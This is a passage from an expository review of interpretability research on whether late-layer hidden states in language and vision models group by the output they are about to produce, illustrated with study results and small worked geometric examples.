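Multiple-choice questions make a good test because questions about anatomy and law can share the answer "B". In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues gave several models 9,181 questions on 57 subjects from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. At every layer, they took the state at the last token of the prompt and looked for clusters, regions where the states are dense. They compared the clusters with the subjects and with the correct letters using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 0 when two groupings agree no better than chance and 1 when they are identical.

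In the early layers, the states cluster by subject. With five solved examples in the prompt, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and subjects reaches 0.82 within the first few layers of Llama-3-8B. Halfway through the model, the number of clusters drops from 60–70 to 10–20. Doimo and colleagues explain that the model now has to choose one of four letters, so states with the same answer gather around that letter's unembedding vector.

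How well the late clusters match the letters depends on whether the team fine-tuned the model on such questions or only put solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | ARI with examples in the prompt | ARI after fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | ARI if clusters matched the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | below 0.05 | about 0.25 | 65% | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.35–0.40 | about 0.45 | 78.5% | 0.51 |
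| Mistral-7B | below 0.05 | about 0.20 | 62% | 0.24 |

The last column is a calculation, not one of the study's results. The ARI compares the clusters with the correct letter, but the rule is about the letter the model is about to give. If the clusters matched the model's own answers perfectly, and the model was right in a share p of cases, the ARI with the correct letter would be ((4p − 1)/3)², assuming that the four letters are equally common and that errors fall evenly on the wrong ones. The fine-tuned models come close to this value, so their late states seem to group mostly by the next token, and their low ARI scores mainly reflect wrong answers.

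The two smaller models don't fit the rule when they are given examples in the prompt. They can answer about as accurately as the fine-tuned versions, yet their late clusters hardly match the letters. In Llama-3-8B, a single cluster contains 70 per cent of the states. Doimo and colleagues point out that a state only has to be on the right side of the boundary between two letters. States close to the boundary on either side can therefore form one cluster and still give correct answers. The rule may work better for confident predictions than for less confident ones.

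*Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) found much clearer grouping without any fine-tuning for the task. It tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of easier questions, with four solved examples in the prompt. Between two neighbouring layers, the ARI with the correct letter jumps from 0.16 to 0.88 in Qwen3-8B, from 0.25 to 0.62 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.31 to 0.61 in Mistral-7B. The easier questions probably account for part of the difference from the 2024 results. The clustering method matters too, because *Isotropy Cliffs* used an algorithm that always returns four groups, while the earlier algorithm determined the number from the data and merged clusters that had no clear gap between them.

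The groups are still loose after the jump. A state is on average only about 7 to 27 per cent closer to states with the same letter than to those with the nearest other letter, judging by the silhouette scores Coskun and colleagues report. The jump also isn't especially late, occurring between layers 16 and 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

At the same layer, the variance of the states collapses into fewer directions. The larger this collapse, the more accurate the model tends to be (a rank correlation of 0.84 across models, datasets and prompts). When the researchers spread the variance out again just after the collapse, the clusters became less distinct and accuracy fell significantly, which is some evidence that the model uses the new arrangement. But spreading the variance may also weaken the differences between letters relative to everything else, so the experiment doesn't show that the model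 needs the clusters themselves.

A model can group states by answer and still keep information about the subject. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), flat boundaries separated texts from different academic fields best at the last layer of Mistral-7B, at 99.77 per cent, and 14 of 15 pairs of fields were separable. Those texts were not the MMLU questions, but the subject of those questions could easily remain readable too, even if it no longer determined which states were close together.

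### Models that output something other than the next token

The rule extends to other networks if late states group by whatever the network has to output, and image classifiers fit this version well. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), the states of three classifiers formed a single cloud through most of the layers and split into clusters only near the end. Grouping by category in the late layers helps a classifier because the image's category is its output, but a language model answering "B" would not benefit in the same way from grouping by subject.

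In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) compared vision and language models with a single measure. They fitted a region, which they call a capsule, around 50 examples of a concept. A state is inside the capsule if its length and its angle to the examples' average direction are both within the examples' ranges. They then tested equal numbers of new examples with and without the concept. The disentanglement score is the share of the states inside the capsule that have the concept, so 0.5 means no separation.

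In several vision encoders, the score rises towards the last layers. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B it generally falls, most of all for lexical concepts, which are groups of occurrences of the same word or related words. The rule plausibly explains the fall. Every occurrence of "minute" enters the model as the same token vector, so the concept is almost trivial to separate at the start. But different words follow "minute" in different sentences, and late states that predict different words should spread out.

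CLIP's vision encoder learns to match images with captions rather than to predict words, so its final state has to express what is in the image. Tang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch and measured the widest angle between a concept's examples and their average direction. During training, this angle shrank from about 67 to 44 degrees in the final block but grew in blocks 2 to 8. This fits the wider version of the rule, although narrower concept regions aren't necessarily better separated if they also move closer together.

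The vision results are also weaker than the contrast suggests. Averaged over layers, the score is 0.551 in the better of the two CLIP models and 0.504 in the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL. The capsules in that encoder cover about 95 per cent of new examples of the concept, so this score implies that they also cover about 93 per cent of images without it. The example furthest from the average sets the width of the capsule, so one unusual image can make it far too wide.

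A translation encoder is a harder case because it passes its states to a separate decoder, which produces the translation. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) tracked 101 basic concepts in 39 languages through the 12 encoder layers of a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's model for translating between 200 languages. Between layers 6 and 10, the average cosine distance between words for the same concept fell by 43 per cent, from 0.240 to 0.136, while the distance between different concepts hardly changed (0.466 and 0.462). The words for "water" in two languages need the same translation into a third, so this result also fits the rule if we replace "next token" with "what the decoder should output".

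At the last layer, the distance within a concept grows again, by 45.5 per cent to 0.198. The distance between concepts grows by a similar proportion, 47.1 per cent, to 0.680. The ratio of the two distances barely changes, from 3.40 to 3.43, so states that call for the same output hardly separate relative to other states. Mathewson attributes the growth to the last layer widening the narrow cone in which all the states lie. A shrinking shared component would have this effect without rearranging the states.

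That can't be the whole explanation, because pronouns and verbs spread out across languages at the last layer, whereas concrete nouns such as "rain" and "tree" don't. Mathewson suggests that the encoder is preparing grammatical details, such as person and number, for the decoder. If so, the words for "we" in two languages may require slightly different outputs. But every word appeared in the English sentence "I saw a … near the river", which suits a noun and makes little sense with a pronoun or a verb, so the sentence may have caused some of the difference.

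### One word with different continuations

The two senses of an ambiguous word are the clearest exception to the rule. Scott and colleagues found that in late layers, the states for the two uses move somewhat closer together while the predictions after them keep separating. Among these late layers, only Qwen's last, where the states separate again, fits the rule.

Their sentences can test only half of the rule, because they kept only pairs whose predictions differed. Pairs that lead to the same next token might come together much more. The angle would then still carry information about the prediction, even though the average distance between the two senses fell.

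Concept directions give the rule some looser support. Yang and colleagues found a late reversal that puts statements calling for the same answer on the same side, whichever instruction the model received. Henry reports a late loss of separation, which also fits the rule because whether a passage is formal or credible seldom determines its next token.

Haim and McNamee found a correlation between late angles and predictions. This is the most direct evidence for the rule, but it seems to contradict the result for ambiguous words.

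### How a small angle can hide a large difference

Two states separated by a small angle can produce very different predictions. Suppose the unembedding receives the states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their cosine is 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, with unembedding vectors (0, 50) and (0, −50), the first state produces logits of 5 and −5, and the second produces −5 and 5. Each state makes a different token almost certain, and the KL divergence between the two predictions is about 10.

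The unembedding vectors in this example are so long only because the states are so short. If the states were normalized to length 64, as in a model with 4,096 dimensions, unembedding vectors of length 0.8 would produce the same logits.

Tripling the length of both states in the example would raise the KL divergence to about 30 at the same angle, but only in a logit lens that skips the final normalization. The logit lens Scott and colleagues used may have skipped it. In the model itself, normalization removes the length, so growth in length alone can't explain why predictions separate.

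With normalization, the explanation must be that the unembedding gives some directions much more weight than others. Suppose the states have a third coordinate that the unembedding ignores, and the two states in a middle layer are (1, 0, 0.3) and (1, 0, −0.3). They are 33 degrees apart, but the logit lens gives them identical predictions. If later layers cancel the difference along the third coordinate and add a smaller one along the second, the states become (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0). The angle falls to 11 degrees, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 10.

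Something like this probably happens in real models, since the trained lens that Lombardo and colleagues used recovers part of the prediction long before the logit lens does. Late layers evidently move information into directions that the unembedding reads.

In Llama and Qwen, however, the cosine distance between the two lists of logits also falls in the late layers. This can happen even if the unembedding magnifies the difference between the states, because cosine depends on the overall level of the logits, while softmax depends only on the gaps between them. For example, the logits (5, −5) and (−5, 5) have a cosine of −1. Adding 100 to every logit gives (105, 95) and (95, 105), which have a cosine of 0.995 but produce the same predictions. A real vocabulary also contains tens of thousands of implausible tokens, whose logits can dominate the cosine while having almost no effect on the prediction.

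### An average and a correlation

The two studies also report different statistics. Scott and colleagues followed an average distance through the layers. Haim and McNamee followed a correlation across nearly half a million pairs of tokens, and this correlation can rise while the average distance falls.

For example, suppose the KL divergences between the predictions from four pairs of states are 1, 2, 3 and 4. In a middle layer, the distances between the states in each pair are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.55 and have a rank correlation of zero with the KL divergences. In a late layer, the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the average has dropped to 0.25 and the rank correlation has risen to 1.

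A component that all states share would affect the two statistics very differently. If the shared component has length s, and each state also has an individual part of length r at right angles to it, the cosine distance between two states is

1 − cos θ = r² (1 − cos φ) / (s² + r²)

where θ is the angle between the states and φ the angle between their individual parts. When s grows from r to 2r, every distance falls by 60 per cent. The average falls with them, but the order of the pairs stays the same, and so does the rank correlation. Scott and colleagues used raw cosines, and Haim and McNamee mention no centring in their method either, so only the average is at serious risk from a change in the shared component. Real individual parts vary in length, which would disturb the order somewhat.

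The studies also use different predictions. Scott and colleagues compared the states at each layer with the logit lens predictions from that same layer, so both the states and the predictions can change with depth. Haim and McNamee used the model's final predictions at every layer, so the correlation they measured can rise only if the states rearrange.

The choice of tokens is a less likely source of the conflict. Haim and McNamee's varying tokens were mostly different words, but the correlation also rises with depth for full stops, where they compared one token across many contexts. However, a full stop is followed by a new sentence, not by a continuation that depends on the sense of a word.

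The evidence therefore favours a weaker rule, that within a late layer, states that lead to similar predictions tend to be closer together than states that lead to different ones, whatever happens to the average distance. The multiple-choice results mostly fit this rule, and so do the correlations on Wikipedia text. The small models that Doimo and colleagues tested with examples in the prompt don't fit it well, unless they lack clusters because their predictions are uncertain. The results on ambiguous words contradict the stronger rule, but nobody has tested the weaker one on those words.

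Computing a rank correlation at each layer, across many pairs of uses of the same word, could settle this. The correlation would be between the centred cosine distance of the two states and the KL divergence between the model's final predictions at that word. The sentences should vary the sense and the next token independently. "They walked along the river bank" and "She paid it into the savings bank" use different senses, but a full stop is likely after both. "The savings bank" uses the same sense as the second sentence, but a verb is more likely to follow. Computing the correlation separately for pairs with the same sense would avoid mistaking the effect of meaning for the effect of prediction.

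If the correlation rises in the late layers while the average distance falls, the third and fourth accounts are both right and the weaker rule holds for ambiguous words. If the correlation stays near zero, late angles don't track predictions when the word is held fixed, and the correlation among Haim and McNamee's varying tokens probably comes mainly from differences between words. Their result for full stops makes a rise in the correlation more likely.
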